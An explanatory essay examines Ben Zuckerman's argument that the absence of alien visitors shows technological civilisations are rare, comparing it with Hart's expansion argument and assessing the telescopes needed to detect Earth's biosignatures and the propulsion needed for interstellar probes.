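# Would an expanding civilisation already have reached Earth, given space telescopes and interstellar spacecraft?

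## The argument from telescopes and starships

Astronomers do not know whether our galaxy, the Milky Way, contains other technological civilisations. As far as anyone knows, no extraterrestrial beings or machines are in the solar system, or ever have been. Ben Zuckerman, an astronomer at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks this absence is strong evidence that such civilisations are rare. He reasons that anyone near the Sun with large enough telescopes would have discovered life on Earth, and anyone with interstellar spacecraft could have come to look. The most recent version of this argument is in Zuckerman (2026), *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*.

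In this argument, called the visit argument, a technological civilisation is any group of beings or machines able to build large space telescopes and interstellar spacecraft. A living world is a planet whose life has changed its atmosphere or surface enough for astronomers at another star to recognise it as living. Earth qualifies because photosynthesis keeps its air rich in oxygen.

The visit argument is related to an older and better-known one, the expansion argument. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, argued that a civilisation spreading from star to star would have filled the Galaxy, including Earth, long ago. The physicist Frank Tipler extended the idea in 1980 to machines that build copies of themselves. Both arguments start from the observation that no extraterrestrials have arrived, but they rest on different premises, and the expansion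 argument can fail even if the visit argument holds.

### Distances, speeds and ages

The Milky Way is a disc of stars roughly 100,000 light-years across. A light-year, the distance light travels in a year, is about 9.5 trillion kilometres. The Galaxy has between 100 and 400 billion stars; Zuckerman uses a figure of 200 billion. The nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light-years away, about 270,000 times as far as the Sun is from Earth. About 500,000 single stars within 650 light-years are broadly like the Sun, which Zuckerman defines as having between 0.44 and 1.25 times its mass. He assumes that 200,000 of them are more than 4.5 billion years old, the time technological life took to appear on Earth.

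Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second, a speed written as c. The two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, are leaving the solar system at less than 20 kilometres a second. At that speed, a trip to the nearest star would take more than 60,000 years. Nobody has built a ship that can travel at one per cent of the speed of light (0.01c), but such a ship would reach the nearest star in a little over 400 years. It would cover 100 light-years in 10,000 years and the width of the Galaxy in ten million.

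Those times are short compared with the ages of stars. The Sun and Earth are about 4.6 billion years old, and the oldest stars in the Galaxy are around 13 billion. A planet that formed two billion years before Earth and developed at the same pace would have had astronomers two billion years ago. Even a ten-million-year crossing would have taken only 0.5% of that head start, so distance alone does not explain why no other civilisation is here.

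The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the puzzle usually named after him over lunch at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950, when he asked his colleagues where everybody was. *Where Is Everybody?* (Jones, 1985) collects letters from Fermi's three companions at the lunch. One of them, Herbert York, remembered Fermi estimating that visitors should have come many times over. York recalled less clearly that Fermi then suggested why they had not: interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or civilisations might not last long enough.

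Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, concludes that Fermi doubted interstellar travel, not the existence of extraterrestrials, and credits Hart with the inference from "they are not here" to "they do not exist". Gray is convincing on Hart's priority, having found no printed use of the phrase "Fermi paradox" before 1977. His reading of Fermi is shakier, because it relies on remarks that York told Jones to discount, and his quotation from York begins just after the estimate that visitors were overdue. Ćirković (2016) replied in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* that who named the problem doesn't affect whether it is real.

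### The premises of the visit argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Long-lived technological civilisations build telescopes that can recognise a living world at 100 light-years or more.
2. They can cross such a distance in a time that is short beside their own lifespan.
3. If these civilisations were common, many of them would have passed near the Sun since Earth became recognisable as a living world.
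4. At least some of those would have been curious enough to come, or to send a probe (an uncrewed interstellar spacecraft).
5. A visit would have left something that we would have noticed.
6. We have noticed nothing.

Therefore technological civilisations are not common.

Telescopes set this argument apart. Without them, a crew would have hundreds of thousands of stars to choose from, but a civilisation that had already found oxygen in Earth's air would have a reason to choose the Sun. Zuckerman (2021), in *'Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System*, compares this with the exploration of Mars, which space agencies chose over the other planets because telescopes had long given them a reason to go. Earth's air has contained oxygen for about two billion years, so a civilisation could have found the planet when microbes were its only inhabitants. The premise therefore does not require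 the civilisation to know about humans, whose radio signals have travelled little more than 100 light-years.

The second premise allows for a slow ship if the civilisation is patient. Zuckerman imagines a civilisation that lasts a billion years and passes 100 light-years from Earth. At 0.01c the trip takes 10,000 years, which is a hundred-thousandth of the civilisation's lifespan, or the equivalent of about a third of a day for a person who lives to 100. This comparison depends on the assumed billion-year lifespan. A civilisation that lasts 100,000 years would spend a tenth of its existence on the crossing, and one that lasts 5,000 years would end before the ship arrived.

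Many civilisations would have passed near the Sun because stars drift relative to one another. They move at tens of kilometres a second, so the Sun's neighbours change every few million years. Over two billion years, a great many stars have come within 100 light-years and left again. The argument requires only that a civilisation was nearby at some time after oxygen had built up in Earth's atmosphere.

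The premise about curiosity is stronger the more civilisations passed by. If a hundred passed and each had a one in ten chance of sending a ship, the probability that none did is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If only three passed, that probability is 73 per cent. The argument therefore counts strongly against a crowded Galaxy but only weakly against a sparse one. The calculation also assumes that each civilisation decides independently. If some common cause keeps all long-lived civilisations at home, the number that passed makes no difference.

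Our having noticed no visitors shows that none came only if we would have noticed them, which is why the argument needs the fifth premise. Zuckerman expects that a probe would orbit Earth, high enough to stay up for a cosmically long time. The zoo hypothesis proposes that extraterrestrials know of Earth and deliberately stay out of sight, but Zuckerman replies that visitors who arrived before there were people would have had no one to hide from. If a ship came a billion years ago, stayed for a century and left little behind, the fifth premise is false, and we would merely believe that nobody had arrived in Zuckerman's sense.

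### How the argument developed

In the early 1970s, Zuckerman and his colleague Patrick Palmer carried out the first extensive search for radio signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, covering about 670 stars within roughly 80 light-years of Earth.

Zuckerman (1981), in *Space telescopes, interstellar probes and directed panspermia*, pointed out that giant space telescopes could measure the distances, motions and atmospheres of planets around other stars. This would make uncrewed interstellar missions far cheaper, much as ground-based astronomy had made it cheaper to explore the planets of the Solar System. He proposed an accelerator in space, at least 100,000 kilometres long, to fire pods containing trillions of living spores. With telescopes to pick the targets, it could reach every interesting planet within 100 light-years. He concluded that if the Galaxy holds numerous long-lived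 civilisations, as people often argued, life on Earth may well have come from elsewhere through this kind of deliberate seeding, called directed panspermia.

In 1981 Zuckerman supposed that civilisations are abundant and inferred that one might have sent something here. The later argument infers a lack of civilisations from the lack of visitors, but it does not rule out the earlier idea. Life on Earth is at least 3.5 billion years old, considerably older than the oxygen that would have revealed it to a distant telescope. If a pod of spores had started life here, it would have arrived before anyone could have recognised Earth as a living planet, and the trace it left would be life on Earth itself.

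Zuckerman and Hart edited the book *Extraterrestrials: Where Are They?* in 1982. Zuckerman made the visit argument itself in a 2002 article for the magazine *Mercury*, which he posted online as a preprint in 2019. He wrote in the abstract that the combination of space telescopes and interstellar spaceships "guarantees" that someone would have come here long ago if civilisations were common, but in the text he claimed only "strong evidence". The premises support only the weaker claim, because it is a judgement of likelihood that at least some civilisations would be curious, or that a visit would leave a trace.

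In 2017 astronomers saw 'Oumuamua, the first known object from outside the solar system to pass through it, and the following year Shmuel Bialy and Avi Loeb suggested that it might be a probe. Zuckerman replied that nobody would have had a reason to send it. At 26 kilometres a second it would have taken at least 50,000 years to get here, and it would have spent only a few months near Earth. The senders could have studied Earth from home with a space interferometer (several telescopes whose combined light shows detail as fine as a single telescope as wide as the distance between them), in more detail and for tens of thousands of years. He concluded that the only probe worth sending was one that would stay for a long time, probably in close orbit around Earth.

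This supports the fifth premise, since a probe that stays is easier to notice than one that flies past. It supports the fourth less well, because the better a civilisation can see Earth from home, the less it would learn by travelling here. Zuckerman therefore has to hold that telescopes make a flyby pointless but a long visit attractive.

Zuckerman also weakened his claims between drafts. In the March 2021 preprint, he wrote that the absence of a motive "proves" that 'Oumuamua is not an alien creation. In the version published in *Astrobiology* in December 2022, he changed "proves" to "attests" and the "logical impossibility" of an alien flyby to a "logical implausibility". He also added that nobody can know for certain what would motivate a species perhaps guided by artificial intelligence, so his arguments are only arguments.

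The April 2026 paper is mostly about radio searches, with the visit argument in a late section. Zuckerman now supposes that a civilisation that has found Earth might first send signals, perhaps for millennia. If no reply came, it would have to give up or send a spacecraft, and he argues from human history that it would send one. In a new calculation, he counts about two million old Sun-like stars that have passed within 100 light-years since Earth's air became oxygenated, or one in 10,000 of all such stars in the Galaxy. From this he infers an upper limit on the order of 10,000 civilisations.

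That limit applies to fewer civilisations than the paper's abstract suggests. In the abstract, he writes that no alien civilisation seems to have passed within about 100 light-years during the past few billion years. In the body of the paper, he claims only that none of the passing stars had a "curious, communicative" civilisation. Any number of civilisations that keep to themselves could have passed.

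### One trip or a chain of settlements

The visit argument requires a single journey, by a civilisation that is already near the Sun and has picked out Earth, while the expansion argument requires a chain of journeys. Hart imagines expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, then further expeditions from those colonies, and so on until the settlement front, the moving boundary between settled and unsettled stars, has crossed the Galaxy. On his figures, this takes less than two million years. The expansion argument does not depend on telescopes, because the settlers reach the Sun in the course of reaching every star. Hart saw no real chance that all of them would overlook it.

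Gray lists four things that such an argument assumes: that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the worlds they colonised, and that the colonised state would last for many millions or billions of years. Zuckerman needs only the first of these, and only for distances up to about 100 light-years, but he makes other assumptions about telescopes, passing stars, curiosity and lasting traces. Both arguments fail if no ship can survive the trip to even the nearest star.

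Hart and Zuckerman also differ over what must be absent. Hart starts from what he calls "Fact A", that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He allows that some may have visited in the past, so long as none of them settled. An abandoned probe on the Moon would be consistent with Fact A but would refute Zuckerman's sixth premise.

Hart's argument, if it works, supports a much stronger conclusion than Zuckerman's limit, which leaves room for thousands of civilisations in the Milky Way alone. One expanding civilisation anywhere in the Galaxy would be enough to put settlers on Earth, so their absence suggests to Hart that there are few other civilisations and quite possibly none. Tipler went further and concluded that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the Universe. Williams (2026), in *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*, reports that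 the Columbia University astronomer David Kipping has since developed a cosmological version of the Hart–Tipler reasoning.

Suppose that civilisations are numerous and curious, but each stays in its home system for hundreds of millions of years and sends one probe to every living world within 100 light-years. The expansion argument then fails, because no settlement front ever forms and we can't infer anything about the number of civilisations from the absence of colonists on Earth. The visit argument still holds, because some of their home stars would have passed close enough to the Sun for them to send a probe to Earth, and that probe ought to be here.

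Suppose that only one other civilisation ever arose, 30,000 light-years away, and that its home star never came near the Sun. No one within 100 light-years ever observed Earth with a telescope, so the visit argument gives no reason to expect a ship, and the lack of one is no evidence against that civilisation. But if its colonies kept founding new colonies, ships moving at 0.01c would have needed three million years of flying time to reach the Sun, plus the stops along the way. If they had started a billion years ago, settlers would be here by now, so the expansion argument would rule that civilisation out even though its astronomers had never detected Earth.

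## What a distant telescope could learn about Earth

The visit argument assumes that astronomers 100 light-years away could pick Earth out beside the Sun and tell that it has life. James Larkin, an astronomer at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains how hard this is in an appendix to Zuckerman's *Why SETI Will Fail* (2019), the online version of the 2002 magazine article. In visible light, Earth is ten billion times fainter than the Sun. From 30 light-years away, the two would appear 0.1 arcsecond apart, the apparent width of a half-millimetre object seen from a kilometre away.

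The contrast is much smaller in the mid-infrared. At wavelengths near 10 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), Earth glows with its own heat, and the Sun is only about a million times brighter. But the smallest angle a telescope can resolve, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the telescope's width, so a telescope working at 10 microns has to be about 20 times as wide as one working in visible light to separate the same planet from its star.

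### Removing the starlight

A coronagraph is an instrument inside a telescope that blocks a star's light. *The Habitable Worlds Observatory Technology Development Plan* (Bolcar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the one NASA wants for its next large space telescope. The telescope focuses the starlight onto a small mask, which stops most of it. Some light bends around the mask's edge, and further masks catch much of that. Tiny flaws in the mirrors scatter the remaining light into speckles, which can look just like planets. A camera measures the speckles, and a computer reshapes two deformable mirrors, each with 96 rows of 96 actuators, to cancel them in a zone beside the star. The cycle repeats until the starlight left in that zone is about a ten-billionth of the star's brightness.

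The zone then has to stay dark. A spectrum of an Earth-like planet takes hours or days of exposure, perhaps weeks, and in that time the leftover light must not vary by more than about one part in 100 billion of the star's brightness. For the most critical errors, the shape of the incoming light waves must therefore hold steady to a few picometres, when a hydrogen atom is about 100 picometres across. The instrument uses the rejected starlight to track and correct any drift. Astronomers can also roll the telescope, which rotates the speckles but leaves the planet in the same place in the sky.

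A starshade does the same job by blocking the starlight before it reaches the telescope. It is a separate spacecraft that unfolds a screen tens of metres wide and flies between the telescope and the star. The screen has petals round its edge because light would bend around a plain disc into the middle of its shadow. A screen 35 metres wide has to be at least 36,000 kilometres from the telescope to cover a star without covering a planet 0.1 arcsecond to the side, and it has to fly thousands of kilometres sideways to reach the next target. Nobody has flown a starshade yet. *Habitable Worlds Observatory's Concept and Technology Maturation* (Feinberg, Sitarski and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out of NASA's basic design but keeps it as a possible later addition.

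A nulling interferometer combines the light from several telescopes so that the star's light cancels out. In the simplest version, two telescopes face the star, and its light reaches both at the same moment. The instrument delays one beam by half a wavelength, so that the crests of one meet the troughs of the other. A planet is slightly to one side of the star, so its light travels further to one telescope than to the other. If the extra distance is also half a wavelength, the planet's two beams reinforce each other. At a wavelength of 10 microns, this happens for Earth seen from 30 light-years away when the telescopes are about 10 metres apart, and from 100 light-years away when they are just over 30 metres apart.

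A star is a small disc, and two telescopes don't cancel the light from all of it well enough. Larkin credits Michael Shao and Roger Angel with independently showing in 1990 that four or more telescopes make the dark region wide enough to cover the whole disc.

### What a spectrum would reveal

With the starlight removed, the planet appears as a single dot. A spectrograph spreads that dot's light out by wavelength, and each gas in the atmosphere produces dark bands at the wavelengths it absorbs. More gas generally makes a deeper band. Oxygen has a band at 0.76 microns, at the far red end of visible light. Ozone, which forms when sunlight acts on oxygen, absorbs strongly in the ultraviolet near 0.25 microns and in the mid-infrared near 9.7 microns. Methane has bands at 1.65 microns and near 8 microns, and water vapour has several in the near-infrared.

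Oxygen is better evidence of life when methane is present too, because the two gases don't last long together. Arney, Parenteau and colleagues (2026), in *Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO)*, put the lifetime of methane in Earth's air at about ten years, so something must keep replacing it. According to *The Detectability of Earth's Biosignatures Across Time* (2018), the only realistic biosignature is a "triple fingerprint" of oxygen or ozone, methane and water vapour.

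Earth would be hard to identify by this standard. Its oxygen chemistry destroys methane so fast that less than two parts per million remain, and Arney and colleagues expect that so little would be difficult to detect with NASA's planned telescope, even on an exact copy of Earth. The methane band near 8 microns is easier to detect, so an infrared interferometer would have a better chance of finding both gases.

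Oxygen can build up without life, so observers who found it without methane would have to rule out lifeless sources. Ultraviolet light splits water vapour high in an atmosphere, the hydrogen escapes to space, and the oxygen stays behind. Little water vapour gets that high on Earth, but more would on a planet with little nitrogen, or on one hot enough to be losing its oceans. A planet with more than about 50 times Earth's ocean water could also accumulate oxygen, because the weight of the water suppresses the processes that normally use up oxygen. On a very dry planet, light can break up carbon dioxide, leaving oxygen and a lot of carbon monoxide.

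Astronomers can test for each of these by estimating the atmosphere's pressure from how it scatters blue light, looking for land, checking that the planet is not too close to its star, and searching for carbon monoxide. Earth would pass because it has a thick nitrogen atmosphere, continents, a temperate orbit and hardly any carbon monoxide. These tests require a better spectrum than an initial detection of oxygen does, but a civilisation that could take one would have no reason to dismiss Earth as a false alarm.

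### How large the telescope must be

NASA's coronagraph design can detect a planet only if its angle from the star is at least about three times the wavelength divided by the telescope's width. To measure Earth's oxygen band, a telescope would need a mirror just under 5 metres wide at 30 light-years, about 14 metres at 100, and more than 90 metres at 650. The Habitable Worlds Observatory, with a mirror of 6 to 8 metres, could measure that band on a twin of Earth only out to about 40 to 55 light-years, roughly half the distance in Zuckerman's argument. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, which has a shorter wavelength, so at that wavelength a 6-metre mirror would be just wide enough to separate Earth from the Sun at 100 light-years.

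Earth's brightness also falls with the square of the distance. Compared with a telescope 30 light-years away, one at 100 light-years needs 11 times the mirror area to collect the same amount of light in the same time, and one at 650 light-years needs 470 times the area. At 100 light-years, a square metre of mirror would receive about 100 photons a day of the green and yellow light that Earth reflects, and at 650 light-years it would receive two or three.

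Longer exposures can partly make up for a small mirror. By Zuckerman's figures, roughly a thousand old Sun-like stars lie within 100 light-years of any point in our part of the Galaxy. A civilisation that spent two weeks observing each one would finish in about 40 years, and the Sun would stay in range for hundreds of thousands of years.

Zuckerman also imagines a much larger instrument, one that could tell continents from oceans, because he thinks that technology can develop only on a planet with both. He takes features 3,000 kilometres across, seen from 200 parsecs (650 light-years) at a wavelength of 8,000 angstroms, which is 0.8 microns. At that distance, the features span an angle of

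3,000 km ÷ (6.2 × 10^15 km) ≈ 4.9 × 10^-13 radians.

The baseline, meaning the distance between the outermost telescopes of the interferometer, is then roughly

wavelength ÷ angle = (8 × 10^-7 m) ÷ (4.9 × 10^-13) ≈ 1.6 × 10^6 m,

or 1,600 kilometres. The usual formula for a round telescope has an extra factor of 1.22, which brings the result to Zuckerman's figure of about 2,000 kilometres. He suggests placing the telescopes in space, on large asteroids or on airless moons.

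A long baseline gives finer detail but collects no extra light. At this resolution, Earth's light is divided among about 14 patches of its disc. Earth's rotation moves a patch at the equator by its own width in less than two hours. To collect even 100 photons from each patch in that time, a perfect instrument would need as much mirror area as a single telescope nearly 100 metres wide. Combining observations from many rotations would reduce the area needed.

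However, the first premise of the visit argument doesn't require a map. A telescope 650 light-years away could separate Earth from the Sun with a baseline of about 33 metres, 50,000 times shorter than the map would need, and a spectrum of the resulting dot would be enough to show that Earth has life.

### How long Earth has looked alive

For most of the two billion years that Zuckerman counts, Earth's air may have held very little oxygen. In *False negatives for remote life detection on ocean-bearing planets* (2017), Reinhard, Olson and colleagues estimated the air's oxygen and methane levels in each period from chemical traces in ancient rocks and models of the oceans and atmosphere. They then calculated which absorption bands would have appeared in Earth's spectrum.

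| Period (years ago) | Oxygen, compared with today | Methane, parts per million | What a telescope might have found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.8 to 2.5 billion | at most 0.001% | 100 to 1,000 | methane |
| 2.2 to 2.0 billion | 1% to 200% | 0.7 to 6 | oxygen and ozone, if levels were high |
| 1.8 to 0.8 billion | 0.05% to 1% | 1 to 20 | perhaps ozone |
| 543 million to now | 25% to 140% | 0.7 to 6 | oxygen and ozone |

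The oxygen band at 0.76 microns is noticeable only once the air has about 1% of today's oxygen. This gives the short estimate, that Earth has been recognisable for about 500 million years, or a little over a tenth of its history. A billion years ago, microbes in the sea were making both oxygen and methane, but other microbes consumed much of the methane before it reached the air. An observer using visible light might have taken Earth for a dead planet. Arney and colleagues think that overlooking such planets may be a bigger obstacle to finding life than false alarms.

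The long estimate relies on ozone, because even a little oxygen produces enough ozone to absorb ultraviolet light strongly. In *The remote detectability of Earth's biosphere through time* (2019), Reinhard, Schwieterman and colleagues simulated a 10-metre space telescope observing a planet with 0.1% of today's oxygen from 16 light-years away. The telescope could clearly detect the ozone in the ultraviolet, but not the oxygen itself. They concluded that an ultraviolet telescope could have found signs of Earth's oxygen continuously for perhaps the last 2.5 billion years. Ozone's mid-infrared band should also be detectable at that oxygen level, according to *Abiotic O2 Levels on Planets around F, G, K, and M Stars* (2015). The 2017 study warned that even the ultraviolet band might have been hard to detect if oxygen was at the low end of its range.

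Zuckerman's two billion years is therefore reasonable for a civilisation that looks for ozone, but about four times too long for one that looks only for oxygen in visible light. The shorter estimate depends heavily on the limits of the telescopes that humans are now designing. A civilisation that had been doing astronomy for a million years would probably also observe in the ultraviolet and infrared, so the longer estimate suits his argument better. But the longer estimate isn't certain, and if the shorter one is right, only about a quarter as many stars passed by while Earth was recognisable.

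Methane could move the date even earlier. Before 2.5 billion years ago, the air held hundreds of times as much methane as it does now. Arney and colleagues regard abundant methane alongside carbon dioxide, with little carbon monoxide, as strong evidence of life on a planet without oxygen.

### Human telescopes so far

In 2002, Zuckerman expected that within 20 years astronomers would have a space telescope able to recognise planets with life out to about 30 light-years. He meant NASA's Terrestrial Planet Finder, which Larkin listed for launch in 2014. NASA abandoned the project, and the European Space Agency abandoned its counterpart, Darwin. No telescope can yet take the spectrum of an Earth-like planet orbiting a Sun-like star.

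NASA's new attempt is the Habitable Worlds Observatory, which its planners hope will examine about 25 planets at the right distance from their stars for liquid water. If a tenth of such planets have recognisable life, as Zuckerman guesses, the chance that at least one of the 25 does is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 per cent. Bolcar and colleagues rate the technology for suppressing starlight at level 3 to 4 on NASA's nine-point readiness scale, and want it at level 5 before a formal review at the end of the decade. Tomaswick (2026) notes in *How NASA Plans to Build the Habitable Worlds Observatory* that NASA could still cancel the project at that point.

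NASA launched the Roman Space Telescope on 30 August 2026 with a coronagraph on board to test some of this technology. NASA JPL's *NASA's Roman Team Snaps Test Coronagraph Image* (2026) reports that the coronagraph's cameras first switched on in space on 22 September. By mid-November the mission team had aligned the telescope's instruments and was about to exercise the coronagraph's deformable mirrors, according to Jspace News' *Roman Space Telescope team aligns its instruments* (2026).

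The infrared approach is further behind. The Large Interferometer for Exoplanets (LIFE), a successor to Darwin, is only a proposal, and *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) lists it as such, although Zuckerman describes it as a European Space Agency mission.

Crawford also mentions a more distant possibility, a telescope that uses the Sun as a lens. The Sun's gravity bends light that grazes its edge, and the rays meet about 550 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. Voyager 1 has covered less than a third of that distance in 49 years. A telescope placed where the rays meet could collect a greatly magnified image of a planet on the opposite side of the Sun. To switch to a star one degree away in the sky, it would have to move sideways almost ten times the distance between Earth and the Sun. It would therefore suit close study of a planet astronomers had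 already found, but not a search through a thousand stars.

This record counts against Zuckerman's 2002 postulate that all civilisations build planet-finding telescopes "soon after the development of technology". He expected the first such telescope less than 50 years after the first serious radio searches. Humans first searched by radio in 1960 and, 66 years later, still have not built one. But even a thousand-year delay matters little to a civilisation that lasts a million years, because it is only 0.1% of its lifetime. The visit argument depends on such civilisations building the telescopes eventually, and nothing in the human record suggests a physical obstacle. After NASA gave up the Terrestrial Planet Finder, astronomers drew up at least three more designs before the Habitable Worlds Observatory. A mirror about twice as wide as the one NASA now plans could measure Earth's oxygen from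 100 light-years away.

The claim that every civilisation would build large space telescopes is harder to support. Zuckerman finds it "inconceivable" that a mature civilisation would not have done so, but the only civilisation we know of has yet to build one that can recognise a planet with life. Some exceptions would not overturn his conclusion. If only half of all civilisations ever built such telescopes, and the rest of his argument held, his upper limit of about 10,000 civilisations in the Galaxy would rise to about 20,000.

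## Whether starships can make the trip

Under Zuckerman's second premise, a civilisation that has recognised Earth as a living world has 10,000 years to cross 100 light-years, which requires a speed of 0.01c, or 3,000 kilometres a second. The fastest spacecraft, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, reaches about a sixteenth of that at its closest approach to the Sun, based on the figure in Corbet (2025), *A Less Terrifying Universe?* It gains that speed by falling towards the Sun and slows down again on the way out. Five craft are leaving the solar system for good (Plait 2026, *NASA has launched five interstellar missions*), but all are far slower than Parker's top speed and none can stop at a destination.

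Zuckerman thinks a probe is worth sending only if it stays, so the ship has to reach 0.01c, survive the crossing and then stop.

### The energy

The kinetic energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed. For one kilogram, that gives

at 0.01c: ½ × (3 × 10^6 m/s)² = 4.5 × 10^12 joules

at 0.1c: ½ × (3 × 10^7 m/s)² = 4.5 × 10^14 joules.

Humanity uses about 6 × 10^20 joules of energy a year. A 1,000-tonne ship, more than twice the mass of the International Space Station, would have 4.5 × 10^18 joules of kinetic energy at 1% of the speed of light, which is what humanity uses in less than three days. At 10% of the speed of light, it would have as much as humanity uses in nine months.

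Wandel (2022) greatly overstates the energy a probe would need relative to world production. He writes that accelerating a 1,000-kilogram probe to 0.1c takes about 10^25 ergs, more than 10,000 times the world's yearly energy production. The first figure is roughly right. An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, and the kinetic energy formula gives 4.5 × 10^17 joules, or 4.5 × 10^24 ergs. But that is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly production of about 6 × 10^20 joules. The mistake probably came from dividing ergs by joules without converting the units, since 10^25 divided by 6 × 10^20 is about 17,000.

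These are minimum figures, since every engine wastes energy. How much it wastes depends on the design.

### Ships that carry their fuel

A rocket moves forward by throwing mass backwards, and until it has burned its fuel it has to accelerate that as well. The rocket equation gives the cost:

mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel = e^(Δv / v_e).

Here Δv is the total change in speed, v_e is the speed of the exhaust, and e is about 2.718. Braking counts towards Δv, so a ship that reaches 0.01c and then stops has a Δv of 0.02c, or 6,000 kilometres a second.

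Chemical rockets can't make the trip, because their exhaust leaves at only about 4.5 kilometres a second and the mass ratio would have more than 500 digits. In the 1960s, engineers in the United States tested fission reactors that heat hydrogen, but those only roughly double the exhaust speed. Fission is useful here only if most of the exhaust is debris from the nuclear reactions themselves, as in the Orion design, which sets off bombs behind the ship. If all the energy from splitting uranium went into the debris, the debris would leave at about 13,000 kilometres a second. The exhaust speeds assumed in the table are about a quarter of that for fission and 10,000 kilometres a second for fusion, which is roughly what the designers of the Daedalus starship expected.

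| Exhaust speed | Mass ratio to reach 0.01c and stop | Mass ratio to reach 0.1c and stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 km/s (fission) | 7.4 | 490 million |
| 10,000 km/s (fusion) | 1.8 | 400 |

To travel at 0.01c, a ship with an empty mass of 1,000 tonnes would need 6,400 tonnes of fission fuel or about 820 tonnes of fusion fuel. In either case, the exhaust would carry energy equal to 5 to 7 per cent of humanity's yearly use. The fission ship would be near its limit, though. In *Pellet Stream Propulsion* (1997), the physicist Jordin Kare estimated that Orion-type fission could achieve at most a couple of per cent of c, which is the total Δv this ship needs to speed up and then slow down.

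Project Daedalus, drawn up by members of the British Interplanetary Society in the 1970s, is still the most detailed design for a fusion starship. They wanted to show that the difficulty of interstellar flight does not explain why we see no other civilisations (Long 2019, *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI*). Their two-stage ship would ignite pellets of deuterium and helium-3 inside a magnetic chamber, accelerate for 3.8 years and carry 450 tonnes of payload past a nearby star at 0.12c. It would need 50,000 tonnes of fuel (Crawford 2017, *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes*). As designed, Daedalus could not stop, and using its second stage as a brake would halve its top speed. Crawford adds that parts of the design would probably not work. Its successor, Project Icarus, has a payload of 150 tonnes and includes braking from the start.

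Helium-3 is so scarce on Earth that the Daedalus team planned to extract it from Jupiter's atmosphere. Robert Freeland's hybrid rocket, one of the designs that Zuckerman cites for reaching 0.01c, instead burns pellets of solid lithium deuteride. The lithium absorbs neutrons from fission and produces tritium, which fuses with the deuterium. Making tritium during the flight is useful on a long voyage because half of any stored supply decays every 12 years. But nobody has yet flown a fusion engine.

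### Ships pushed from home

A ship that leaves its engine behind is not limited by the rocket equation while it speeds up. In 1979 the physicist Clifford Singer proposed firing a stream of pellets, each weighing a few grams, from an accelerator in the outer solar system. In *Questions Concerning Pellet-Stream Propulsion*, Singer (1981) writes that the pellets turn to ionised gas when they reach the ship and bounce off a pusher plate, driving the ship forward. Centauri Dreams' *Clifford Singer* (2014) describes an accelerator 100,000 kilometres long, pellet speeds of up to a quarter of the speed of light, and several dozen stations, spaced 340 times the Earth–Sun distance apart, to keep the stream narrow.

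At a quarter of c, a one-gram pellet has the energy of about 700 tonnes of TNT, and the accelerator would have to accelerate it at nearly three million times Earth's gravity. A ship cruising at 0.01c could use pellets moving at 0.02c, which would need only about 18,000 times Earth's gravity, but existing rail guns reach only a few kilometres a second. Critics also doubted that the stream would hold together as it ran into interstellar dust. Singer replied that pellets heavier than a gram would stay on course, but nobody has tested this over a comparable distance.

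Lasers can also push spacecraft. Light reflecting from a mirror pushes it with a force of twice the beam's power divided by the speed of light, so a 100-gigawatt laser produces about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult. That force would accelerate a gram-scale craft extremely quickly. Breakthrough Starshot, which the billionaire Yuri Milner announced in 2016, was meant to use such a laser array to push a chip on a four-metre sail to 20% of the speed of light within ten minutes. The craft would pass the nearest star about 20 years later.

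The sail would weigh about a gram and have to survive an acceleration of 40,000 times Earth's gravity. If it absorbed even a hundred-thousandth of the beam, each square metre would take in about 60 times as much energy as full sunlight delivers. The laser array would have to correct for atmospheric distortion millions of times a second, and the chip would then have to send signals home across four light-years.

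*How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* (Scientific American, 2025) says Starshot has no more funding and quotes its director, Pete Worden, as saying that it was "on hold". James Benford, who led the sail team, objects in *Starshot is a success part I* (2026) that the project paused in 2024 to restructure and find wider support, and has not been cancelled. He puts the spending so far at $25 million, against the $100 million Milner pledged. Benford is defending his own work, but both accounts report that the teams found no fatal flaw in the plan, and he accepts that the solutions are still concepts at level 2 of the readiness scale and need experiments.

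*Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions* (Williams, 2026) reports that Cornell engineering students have released small free-flying lightsails in orbit, and *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a new ultrathin sail material. But *The Hidden Physics Complicating Interstellar Lightsails* (Tomaswick, 2026) covers a calculation by two researchers in Harbin that light itself exerts a drag on a sail moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

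None of this scales up easily to a ship that could study a planet for centuries. The same 100-gigawatt beam would need about 140 years to bring 1,000 tonnes to 0.01c, and by then the ship would be 0.7 light-years away. Only 1 per cent of the light's energy would become the ship's kinetic energy. Keeping near-infrared light on a sail seven kilometres wide at that distance would require a lens about 1,000 kilometres across. In the 1980s, the physicist Robert Forward proposed a scheme that would have accelerated less than a tonne of payload to 0.11c. Long gives the mass of its lens as 560,000 tonnes.

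### Stopping

A laser or pellet gun at home can't easily brake a ship at its destination. Zuckerman calls deceleration a major problem and suggests using pellets to speed the ship up and a nuclear engine to slow it down. The engine then supplies only half the Δv, which reduces the mass ratio to its square root, from 7.4 to 2.7 for the fission engine and from 1.8 to about 1.35 for fusion. But the engine must start after 10,000 years of disuse.

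Zuckerman also mentions Singer's idea that a ship could brake by running into a stream of slower pellets from behind. Pellets moving at 0.005c take 20,000 years to cover 100 light-years, so the senders would have to fire them 10,000 years before launching the ship, and the pellets would have to stay in line for all that time.

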